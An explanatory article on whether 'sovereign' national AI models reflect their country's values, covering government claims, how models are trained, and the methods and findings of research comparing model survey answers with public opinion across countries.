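# Does an AI model built in a country represent that country's values?

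## What does it mean to say that a model has a nation's values?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast collection of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The most widely used models come from American and Chinese companies, but governments and firms elsewhere are building their own, usually under the name "sovereign AI". One of the reasons they give for the expense is that a model built at home will carry the nation's values, while a foreign model will bring in another country's.

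### The claim for national models

The best-known statement of this idea comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, he argued that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. "It codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history," he said, according to Nvidia's blog.

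Scaria, who covered the session for the business site Zawya, gives a fuller version of Huang's line, in which the country's data does the codifying: "Your country owns the data; it codifies your culture". *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line as if "it" meant sovereign AI, which is a larger claim. A country's books, court rulings and forum posts surely record a good deal of how its people think, but whether a program trained on them ends up with the same outlook is a separate, empirical question. Huang also went beyond the smaller claim when asked what he would do as leader of a developing country, saying he would first "codify the language, the data of your culture into your own large language model".

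Huang also had a commercial interest in making this argument, though it could still be true. BusinessLIVE (2024) noted in its report of the speech that Nvidia dominates the market for high-end AI chips, which anyone building a national model is likely to want. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies selling "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models may end up defining sovereignty on their own terms. Nvidia has since dropped the word "sovereign" from its account of the speech, replacing "sovereign AI" in the earlier version (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*) with "AI adapted for each country".

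Governments have made the same promise, sometimes in stronger terms. In June 2025 India's science minister, Jitendra Singh, launched BharatGen, a government-funded model for 22 Indian languages, as part of a mission to create AI "deeply rooted in Indian values and ethos", according to News On AIR (2025). Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Jitendra Singh Hails BharatGen As India’s First Sovereign Multilingual AI-Driven* (2025) reported that by November Singh wanted AI to reflect the "aspirations, languages and lived experiences of 1.4 billion Indians". Russia has gone furthest by writing values into law. When President Vladimir Putin signed a statute on large AI models in July 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that models must fully correspond to Russian legislation and to "traditional spiritual and moral values", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing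 AI technologies* (2026).

A worry about foreign models motivates the promise. Putin told the AI Journey conference in November 2026 that a model trained on other people's values "imperceptibly suggests those very values to millions of people and shapes their consciousness", according to Kommersant's *Путин* (2026). A year earlier he had warned that models could shape "the semantic space of entire countries", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*. In the 2026 speech he also wanted Russia to prove the advantage of its own values, Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) reports, so he does not seem to object to such influence in itself.

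Democracies have this worry too. South Korea controls Dokdo, a group of islets that Japan also claims. GPT-4, an American model from OpenAI, described the islets' ownership as disputed, while South Korea's government holds that there is no dispute. Yew and colleagues write that this answer prompted Korean efforts to develop sovereign models. That probably overstates the effect of one answer, since the Korean company Naver had announced a large Korean-language model in 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out.

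The term "sovereign AI" covers several aims besides representing a nation's values. Gordon (2026) writes in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that Europe aims to keep personal data at home, while the Middle East and much of Asia aim to grow a local industry. Smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. A model could meet all these aims and still answer moral questions exactly as a foreign model does.

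The word "sovereignty" was also used in computing before AI companies took it up. Yew and colleagues trace "Internet sovereignty" to a Chinese government white paper of 2010. They also point out that Indigenous nations in Canada, which are not states, had been asserting ownership and control of their own data against the federal government since 1998.

Chae and colleagues found no accepted definition of a sovereign model, so they wrote their own. They define it as a model that domestic firms or institutions develop, typically with public money or close ties to a national AI agenda. The developers train it on data gathered or selected to reflect the country's languages, culture and values, and present it as an alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centred models. A plainer term is "national model", meaning a model that a country's own firms or institutions build and present as serving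 that country. This term leaves open whether the model's answers reflect the values in its data.

### How a model is made, and whose hands are in it

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they gather text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and train a program to predict each next word from the words before it (strictly, each next token, which may be only part of a word). The program assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Training then slightly adjusts the program's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developers have a base model. A base model given the opening of a sermon or a party manifesto will continue it, so asking for the model's own opinion at this stage makes little sense.

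The people who contribute most to pretraining are those who wrote the text, nearly all of whom don't know they took part. Chae and colleagues put the English share of the training data at about 92–95% for two American models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3. But language is only loosely tied to country, since Indians, Nigerians and Dutch people also write in English on the web. Engineers influence pretraining too, by deciding which sites to include and which pages to throw out.

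Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also ask annotators, often contractors, to compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce more of the kind that annotators prefer. Some companies also write down principles and have a model grade answers against them. Annotators may live outside the company's country. They follow guidelines written by company staff, so the model's training reflects a mixture of the annotators' judgement and the company's. Executives decide which answers the company will allow its product to give.

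The system prompt comes last. It is a set of instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the user's first message, usually where the user can't see it. It doesn't change the model's weights. An operator who wants the chatbot to describe Dokdo as Korean territory can add a line saying so in a minute, and remove it just as quickly. Operators can also put filters around the model that block certain questions or answers.

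Regulators can intervene at any of these stages. They can restrict what text a company may use, require a test before release, or allow only compliant models into a market. Russia's statute takes the last approach. Interfax reports that the government may define cases in which only models with official "sovereign" or "national" status are allowed.

A model's country of origin, meaning the country where its developer is based, is a rough guide to who shaped it, because many national models start from another developer's weights. The Thai model Typhoon and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, both in the study by Chae and colleagues, derive from Llama 3. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with weights from Qwen, a family of models by China's Alibaba, and that the models of T-Bank and MTS AI are also based on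 Qwen. Russia's state-controlled Sber says that it trains its GigaChat from scratch, on an architecture modelled on that of China's DeepSeek. Borrowing an architecture brings in less outside influence than reusing weights, because an architecture specifies how a model's parts are connected and contains nothing learned from text.

Sometimes the foreign partner does nearly all the work. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic-language model in September 2026 that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built, Gordon reports. The model's country of origin is China by the definition just given, regardless of whose name is on the product. Qatar's effort to develop AI that reflects the nation's cultural identity includes an agreement with the American company Scale AI to do joint research on AI ethics and Arabic culture, according to Gulf Times' *AI and cultural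 identity* (2026).

### What "values" can mean for a program

Whether a language model holds values the way a person does is a question for philosophers of mind, and the dispute over national models doesn't depend on the answer. People can observe only a model's output, and they look at several kinds of it.

The simplest meaning concerns the attitudes a model states. For example, a researcher asks the model to rate from 1 to 10 whether divorce can be justified, and records the number. The answers a model gives when it hasn't been told who to be are its default answers. Telling it to answer as a person from a named country, which is called a country persona, tests how well it can imitate instead.

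Most people ask chatbots for help with tasks rather than asking them survey questions, and a model's values can show in the help it gives. Suppose a user wants a letter telling an elderly father that he cannot move in with them. One model might simply draft the letter, another might draft it but suggest a family meeting first, and a third might dwell on what children owe their parents. A model that rates filial duty highly on a questionnaire might still write the letter without comment, so its behavior in ordinary tasks has to be tested separately.

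A model may also refuse to discuss a head of state or a massacre, or change the subject. A refusal shows that somebody, at some stage, decided the model should avoid the topic, but it expresses no attitude towards the topic itself.

Knowledge of a country is easy to mistake for any of these. Chae and colleagues, for example, asked models which of four festivals was not among the major holidays of Korea's Joseon period. A model can answer correctly, as a foreign historian could, without leaning towards Korean opinion on anything.

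### Resembling, favouring and speaking for

When a minister says that a model has the nation's values, this can mean at least three things, and speakers switch between them without saying so.

Saying that a model has a nation's values can mean three things. The first is that the model resembles the population, so that its answers statistically match those of the country's people. Singh's remark about 1.4 billion Indians is most naturally read this way. The second is that the model favours the state, by taking the government's side on borders, history or leaders, or by serving its interests, whatever the public thinks. The third is that the people have authorised the model to speak for them, through consent or some procedure. An elected member of parliament can have this authority while disagreeing with most voters on most subjects, but even a perfectly representative opinion sample does not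 have it. Political theorists disagree about what confers the authority, but on any account it depends on what the people have done, so testing the model cannot establish it.

People confuse these readings partly because more than one is often true of the same model. For example, a model that says Dokdo belongs to South Korea takes the South Korean state's position and very likely agrees with most South Koreans.

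Under Russia's certification scheme, a model must pass a check against "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" to win "sovereign" or "national" status. Kuteynikov and Popovets explain that these values are the ones listed in a presidential decree. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) revealed draft rules for the check on 30 November 2026. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, paid from the federal budget, would put test questions to each model and compare the replies with reference data, using other neural networks for some of the grading. The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027.

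If a model passes, its replies fit the state's account of what Russians value, at least on the test questions, which the rules would make public and developers could therefore train for. Whether the replies fit what Russians actually think is unknown, because the standard comes from a decree and nobody has to consult a survey. People may endorse every item on an official list and still disagree with the official view of divorce. Parliament did pass the statute, which gives the test some authorisation, but the statute left the procedure to the government. CNews' *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026) reports that Yandex, whose own models might have to take the test, has presented the government with a concept for the national dataset behind it. It would be hard to call the result a mandate from the Russian people. An American model could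 also match Russian survey answers rather well, by luck or because of its training text. It would then resemble Russians without favouring their state, but nobody in Russia would have asked it to speak for them.

Researchers who compare a model's values with a nation's usually take their data on the nation from the World Values Survey (WVS). Social scientists have run the survey every several years since 1981 with a largely unchanged questionnaire, and in most countries they interview a national sample of a thousand or more adults. The seventh round, from 2017 to 2022, covered more than sixty countries. Respondents say how important God is in their lives, whether most people can be trusted, and how justifiable they find divorce, abortion or homosexuality, from never (1) to always (10). The survey records what residents tell an interviewer, which can differ from their government's views.

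The other borrowed tool is the label WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan used it in 2010 to describe the usual subjects of psychological research. Countries with about 12% of the world's people supplied about 96% of the samples in leading journals, and on many measures these subjects were unusual compared with other people. Researchers who study language models adopted the term because many of them find that the models' answers are closest to those of the same populations. WEIRD describes a group of countries, so a model that fits the label may be as close to Dutch opinion as to American opinion.

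## How do researchers measure whether a model agrees with a population?

Researchers ask the model questions from the World Values Survey or a similar poll, turn its replies into numbers and calculate how far they are from the answers people gave. They have to choose a prompt, a way of interpreting the replies and a formula for the distance, and a different choice can change which country the model matches most closely.

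### Three tests under one name

Most of this research goes by the name "cultural alignment", which covers at least three different tests.

The most direct method is to compare a model's default answers, given without any hint about who should be answering, with the population's answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this by giving nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. If a model matches a population closely, users who reveal nothing about themselves will tend to get that population's answers, at least to those questions in that format. The match doesn't show where the model's answers came from.

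Other researchers give the model a country persona. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models to play an average person from each of 20 countries. They used a 24-question survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. The United States was the best-aligned country by a wide margin. By this measure, the models played an average American more accurately than they played an average Turk. The result doesn't show that the models hold American values, or what they would tell a Turkish user who never mentions Turkey.

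Small changes in how the prompt mentions the country can affect how closely a model's answers match the population's. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested several prompts on 101 questions from the WVS. They measured how much closer each prompt moved the model to the country's real answers, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from the country moved it 0.007 closer. Asking it to answer as a person from that country moved it 0.031 closer, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer moved it 0.073 closer. GPT-5.4 is evidently better at predicting national opinion than at role-playing it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the choice of prompt made almost no difference.

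Tests of cultural knowledge, like the question about Joseon-era holidays, have right answers. BLEnD, a larger test by Myung and colleagues, covers everyday life in many countries. Sukiennik and colleagues report that models do much better on it for English and Spanish than for places such as Nigeria and Ethiopia. A model that scores well is less likely to give embarrassing advice about local customs, but it doesn't necessarily share local attitudes. Predicting survey answers also tests knowledge more than opinion, because a model could do it by recalling a published table.

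### Scoring one answer against many people

The simplest measure compares the model with one respondent at a time. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, did this with ten commercial models and the 50,116 people who took part in the latest European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, the score is

1 − |a − m| / R

where a is the person's answer, m is the model's answer and R is the number of answer options. They average this over the questions, and then over all the people in a country or social group.

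The score can't reach zero. On a five-point question, the largest possible difference is 4, so the lowest possible score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. On a question that runs from 0 to 10, there are 11 options, so the lowest possible score is about 0.09.

Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 on a five-point question and the other half answer 5. A model that answers 3 matches the national mean, but it is two points away from every person and scores 0.6 with each of them. A model that answers 1 agrees completely with half the country and scores 0.2 with the other half, so it also averages 0.6. Answers of 2, 4 and 5 average 0.6 too, so every model gets the same average score on this question, whichever answer it gives.

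An average of 0.6 could come from a model that is moderately far from everybody, or from one that is close to one side of the country's main dispute and far from the other. Users would notice the difference at once. Comparing the model with the national mean doesn't help, because nobody in this country holds the mean opinion.

Midpoint answers also never score badly under this formula. On a five-point question, the answer 3 scores at least 0.6 with anyone, and it scores highest where opinion clusters in the middle. A model can therefore score well without taking a position on anything. Wightman and colleagues checked for this by scoring an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. Some social groups agreed with it more than others did, because people differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale. The researchers concluded that this effect could not explain their main findings,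 though it might account for part of them. They name Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as models that tend towards the midpoint, although an appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large also had the highest overall scores of the ten models, at 0.745 and 0.708.

### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing how answers are spread across the options can reveal a split that an average hides. Researchers get the population's spread from a survey. For the model's, they can often use the probability it assigns to each option. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts 70% on option A, 20% on B, 8% on C and 2% on D. If a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count the replies. Both methods usefully treat the variability of one model as if it were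 disagreement among many people, although a user who asks once gets only one answer.

Santurkar and colleagues compare the two spreads with the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the least movement that would turn one distribution into the other, where moving everyone by one place on the scale counts as 1. With N answer options, their score for a question is

1 − W / (N − 1)

Researchers chose this measure because survey options usually have an order. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all". Some other measures would treat the two models as equally wrong.

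The Jensen-Shannon distance is one of those other measures. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used 1 minus this distance as their similarity score. If p is the people's distribution, q is the model's and m is the average of the two, then the distance, in the form that *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives, is

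√( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Some papers, including *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance. A divergence of 0.25 is a distance of 0.5, so numbers from the two kinds of paper can't be compared directly.

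For the divided country, the measures come out as follows.

| Model's answers | Distance from the national mean | Average score with individuals | Wasserstein score | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 half the time, 5 half the time | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Both distribution measures give a perfect score only to the model that reproduces the country's split of answers. The model that always answers 3 gets a Jensen-Shannon score of zero because nobody in the country gave that answer, but its Wasserstein score is the same as that of a model that always answers 1.

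Models often fail to reproduce the disagreement within a population. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. That is the majority view in some groups, but the model's answers showed almost none of the disagreement within them. A study's method can also make a perfect match impossible. Wedgwood and colleagues collected 21,008 answers, one for each combination of model, prompt, question and country. A single answer can't match the range of views in a divided population, however well the model knows the country.

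### Comparing priorities

A researcher may care more about what a model's answers rank highest than about how strict they are. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. It used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether various acts are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral foundations such as care and loyalty.

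They first standardised the ratings. From each rating x they subtracted the respondent's own average, x̄, and divided the result by the standard deviation s of that respondent's ratings. They did the same for each model. Then they took the cosine of the angle between the person's list of standardised ratings, u, and the model's list, v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / √( Σ uᵢ² · Σ vᵢ² )

Standardised ratings have an average of zero, and over n questions their squares add up to n. The bottom of the fraction is therefore n, and the formula becomes

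(1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − x̄)/sₓ) · ((yᵢ − ȳ)/sᵧ)

where y stands for the model's original ratings. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the person's ratings and the model's.

A correlation doesn't change if the model adds the same amount to all its ratings or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Say a person rates divorce 9, abortion 7 and bribery 3 on a ten-point scale of how justifiable they are. A model that rates them 7, 5 and 1 and a model that rates them 5, 4 and 2 both have a perfect correlation of 1 with that person, although both are stricter about all three. Haslett and colleagues wanted this property because people differ in how freely they use high numbers, and the questionnaires are designed to measure what matters most to them. But someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will disapprove of her divorce needs to know how high it rates divorce, which a correlation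 doesn't show.

Comparing models with individuals also produced an odd result on the moral foundations questionnaire. The Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese, so a model that reproduced the Chinese average perfectly would have seemed slightly more American than Chinese. This would have made the main result on this questionnaire hard to interpret, but Haslett and colleagues ran a further test and found that each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

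### The deviation ratio

Sukiennik and colleagues ran into a different difficulty. Whatever country they named, the models gave answers close to a moderate global average. Countries whose people really are near that average then looked well represented by coincidence, and by simple error India came first. To correct for this, they introduced a "deviation ratio". As printed, it is

(average distance of the country's human scores from the global human average) ÷ (average difference between the model's scores and the country's human scores)

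The paper's text describes the top half as the distance of the *model's* scores from the global average. But the top half of the printed formula contains only human scores, so it is the same for every model.

If the researchers calculated the ratio as printed, it is a country's distance from the global average divided by the model's error for that country. For any one country, it ranks models in the same order as their error would. Across countries, the same error produces a higher score for a more unusual country. If a model misses two countries by 10 points each, and one lies 20 points from the global average and the other 10, their ratios are 2 and 1. A model that ignored the persona and always gave the global average would score exactly 1 for every country. Fifteen of the 20 countries in the published ranking are below 1, so on this reading the models did worse for most countries than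 if they had always given the global average. The United States scored 1.99, but the ratio alone can't show how much of that comes from the models' accuracy and how much from Americans being unusual.

The version in the text has a worse problem, because it rewards a model for exaggerating how a country differs from the global average. If a country lies 10 points above that average on every dimension, a model that places it 15 points above is off by 5 and gets a ratio of 3. A model that places it 5 points above is also off by 5 but gets a ratio of 1. Under the printed formula, both would get 2.

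### How easily the answers move

All these formulas assume that a model has a reasonably steady answer to measure. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early challenge to that assumption. It studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with no neutral option. Of twelve earlier papers that had used the test on language models, ten had pressed the model to pick an option. Without that pressure, even the most compliant of the ten models Röttger and colleagues tested gave a usable answer only about three-quarters of the time, and several gave none. The models rarely refused outright. More often they gave arguments for both sides, which the test cannot record.

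The wording of the prompt also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Its answers conflicted in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. When the researchers had it write blog posts and opinion pieces instead of choosing from set answers, it switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and never the other way round.

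Models newer than GPT-3.5 also change their answers when the format of a question changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

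Adding a neutral option can make a finding disappear. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when they made the model choose between countries on a four-point scale. But when they added a fifth option for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Forced choices may still reveal a real leaning that the neutral option conceals, and that leaning could matter in a task that leaves no room for neutrality. They are weak evidence about ordinary conversations, though, because there the model is free to decline the comparison.

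The critics' evidence suggests that a model's general political leaning can survive changes of wording that make its exact position meaningless. In the paraphrase experiments of Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and the French model Mistral 7B shifted widely between positions but never left the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on similar grounds, citing Rozado's finding that models leaned the same way on a range of questionnaires. But deciding whether a model is closer to Danish or Dutch opinion requires fairly exact positions.

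### Refusals, memorised surveys and real use

Models tend to refuse the questions on which people disagree most. Of the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested, five declined some WVS items, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. The comparison of default WVS answers excludes those five. More models answered when playing a Chinese or American citizen, so that comparison excludes only three. The default and persona results therefore cover somewhat different sets of models.

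Wightman and colleagues kept all their models and instead dropped any question that at least one model refused in all 20 attempts. This removed eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. The eight included the two questions that human respondents also skipped most often, one on where people place themselves between left and right and one on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Dropping the eight questions lowered the overall agreement score for nine of the ten models, although one might expect it to rise, so the effect of refusals is hard to predict.

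Refusals can also give one model a misleading advantage over another. In the prediction test by Wedgwood and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved 0.075 closer to the human answers, and GPT-5.4 moved 0.073 closer. But Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions, compared with almost 97% for GPT-5.4.

Models may also have been trained on the survey used to test them. The WVS is decades old, and Wightman and colleagues think it highly likely that current models have memorised its questions and results, along with papers about using it on models. This was one reason they turned to the European Social Survey, but that survey has run since 2002, and they did not test whether the models had memorised it too. Memorised results would help a model most when it has to imitate or predict a named country's answers. They would do less to shift its default answers towards any one country, since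 the published tables cover dozens.

Answering a survey is also different from helping a user. Khan and colleagues tried to get closer to real use with a hiring task. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models to rate the applicants. The results were no steadier than the survey's, so a test that resembles real use needs as much checking as a questionnaire. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but hardly changed the preference about hierarchy.

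### What a trustworthy comparison needs

The most common remedy is to ask each question several times. Wightman and colleagues asked every question 20 times and used each model's most frequent answer. To see how much chance affected the results, they repeatedly drew new samples from the 20 replies. The most frequent answer never changed in about three-quarters of cases, which fits an earlier finding by Moore and colleagues that models are fairly consistent on such questions. But for DeepSeek V4, it changed at least once on 23 of 45 questions. The models' overall scores shifted from sample to sample, while the differences between countries and social groups held steady. Wightman and colleagues concluded that these differences are meaningful but that a particular score "does not carry much meaning".

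Asking a question 20 times in the same words, however, accounts only for random variation in the answers. It doesn't show the effect of wording, which Wightman and colleagues did not vary. Santurkar and colleagues reran their analysis with other prompt templates and option orders, and report that their results held. Researchers comparing nations should do the same and publish the range of results.

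Another remedy is to let models reply in free text, which leaves room for them to hedge or refuse. Wightman and colleagues did this only partly, since their prompt still asked for a whole number. Röttger and colleagues went further by asking for blog posts. The answers became slightly more stable, but that may only be because the models tended to disagree with everything in that format.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) had models imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write their replies in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, without naming a country. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers then calculated the share in favour for each topic and correlated these shares with the real ones. Not asking for the model's own opinion avoids the stock reply that an AI has none, and imagining ten people produces a spread of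 answers. But these answers reflect what the model expects people to think, so the method partly measures prediction rather than the model's default answers. A model could describe a conservative public accurately and still give its users liberal advice.

Their study also shows why a model's score needs to be compared with scores between human populations. On the same measure, most pairs of national publics they examined had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. A model with a correlation of 0.8 with Denmark might therefore have much the same correlation with the United States, so the Danish figure alone would be weak evidence of whose values it shares. They also measured how consistent each public was with itself by repeatedly resampling its answers. These correlations ran from 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were less consistent than that. Santurkar and colleagues used a more intuitive comparison,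 finding that on most topics models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change.

Researchers can also choose whichever combination of prompt, questions and formula gives the neatest result. Khan and colleagues recommend announcing these choices before running the test, as many psychologists now do, and inviting others to try to disprove the finding. They still see some value in surveying models, and allow that the answers may be stable in particular circumstances. Röttger and colleagues similarly ask for claims about specific settings instead of general ones. For example, a study might defensibly conclude that one version of a model gave advice closer to Danish than to American opinion when users wrote to it in Danish about family life, and that the gap was larger than any change the researchers could produce by rewording the prompt.

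## Do models answer like the people of the country that built them?

Researchers first asked this about American models because those were the models most people used in 2023. The models' answers were closer to American opinion than to opinion in most other countries. The strength of this finding depended on which Americans and which other countries the researchers compared the models with.

### American models and American opinion

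In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared the nine models with the American public as a whole and with 60 groups within it. Different models resembled different groups. The base models came closest to lower-income people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, well-off and well-educated people. None of the models reflected the views of people over 65 or widowed people well.

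Later that year, Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries, using questions from the WVS and Pew's international polls. By default, a model from the American company Anthropic answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably make its answers more like those of people who speak these languages.

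*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with large cross-cultural datasets. On psychological tasks, the models most resembled people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. The resemblance fell quickly with cultural distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70, which accounts for about half of the variation). The paper criticizes other researchers for reporting that GPT-3 answers like "humans" without saying which ones. It also describes the models' questionnaire answers as an outlier among the world's populations, so even the closest human match was not necessarily close.

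The extended version of *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) covers five versions of OpenAI's GPT released between May 2020 and May 2024. All five gave survey answers close to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, a group that includes Germany and Sweden as well as the United States. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) examined how the early GPT-3, before OpenAI added much fine-tuning, handled texts instead of survey questions. The model could invert or overwrite the values in a text in culturally predictable ways.

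*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, gives a similar ranking, though there is reason to be careful about it. It compared eight models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with those of 66 countries and regions. Each model was shown five worked examples, then asked what percentage each option should get. GPT-5 had the highest average score on the Wasserstein measure, 0.862. The models generally matched English- and Spanish-speaking countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile well, and countries such as Myanmar and Egypt badly.

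The researchers then calculated how closely the average of all the publics' answers matched each country's, and they give a detailed comparison for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The United States was the model's best match, at 0.897, but the worldwide average matched Americans about equally well. American opinion is fairly near the middle of the world's on these questions, so a model with middling answers will look rather American. DeepSeek-R1 matched some developed countries better than the average did, but it matched most other countries worse, especially developing ones. This indicates a skew towards rich countries, whereas the ranking alone would have suggested a skew towards the United States.

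### Is "American" the right word?

In July 2026 The Economist put World Values Survey (WVS) questions to 25 leading models (results quoted at length in *More biases of AI models*, Why Evolution Is True blog, 2026). It placed the models on two scales that survey researchers use to compare countries, one from traditional to secular and the other from a concern with economic security and safety to a concern with personal freedom. Most models landed in the same quarter of the resulting map as the Western democracies, but they were generally more secular than those countries and more concerned with personal freedom.

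Americans are more religious than most other rich Western publics, so a model that is more secular than nearly all of those publics isn't answering like the average American, though it could be answering like some Americans. The Economist also asked the models questions from a survey of American voters, and the blog's author reads the chart as showing every model much closer to Joe Biden's voters in 2020 than to Donald Trump's. If that is right, the models may reflect the values of one side of American politics rather than those of the country as a whole.

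"Liberal" fits this evidence better, at least on social questions. But the people whom Santurkar and colleagues found closest to OpenAI's assistants were liberal, educated and well-off, and in rich countries these traits tend to go with being secular and accepting divorce and homosexuality. Comparing a model only with national averages can't separate the effects of these traits. A country with many graduates and few churchgoers will score close to the model whichever trait is responsible. To find out, researchers have to compare models with groups inside countries, as Santurkar and colleagues did for the United States.

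The skew also shows when people ask for advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to three American models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in seven languages and covering ten countries. It scored 840 replies against World Values Survey results for those countries. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local public on the study's scale. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. It was wider in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, but in dilemmas about authority at work the advice was less individualist than the public.

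Japan was the exception. The advice there was 0.43 points less individualist than Japanese survey answers, and the paper attributes this to an old stereotype of Japan that the models had absorbed. The models had adjusted too far to Japan, which is a different error from giving everyone the same American advice. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports another pattern, from a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. When asked to estimate the moral concerns of various nations, models guessed too high for Western countries and too low for the rest.

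The models' skew is therefore better described as secular, individualist and socially liberal than as American. Their answers are closest to public opinion in rich Western countries. But nearly all the models in the evidence so far came from American companies, so the skew could still be a result of who built them. Models from a country with different public opinion provide a harder test.

### Twenty models and two publics

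Haslett and colleagues ran the largest such test, in December 2025. They tested ten American models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and ten Chinese models, including models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants for the moral foundations questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants for the WVS. They asked each model every question 20 times in each of six conditions, which combined two languages (Chinese and English) with three persona settings (Chinese, American or none).

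The main comparison used the answers models gave without a persona. It compared Chinese participants with the models' answers in Chinese, and American participants with the models' answers in English. This gave Chinese models a good chance to show a Chinese outlook, but all 20 models were still closer to Americans on moral foundations. Every model that answered all the WVS questions was also closer to Americans on those.

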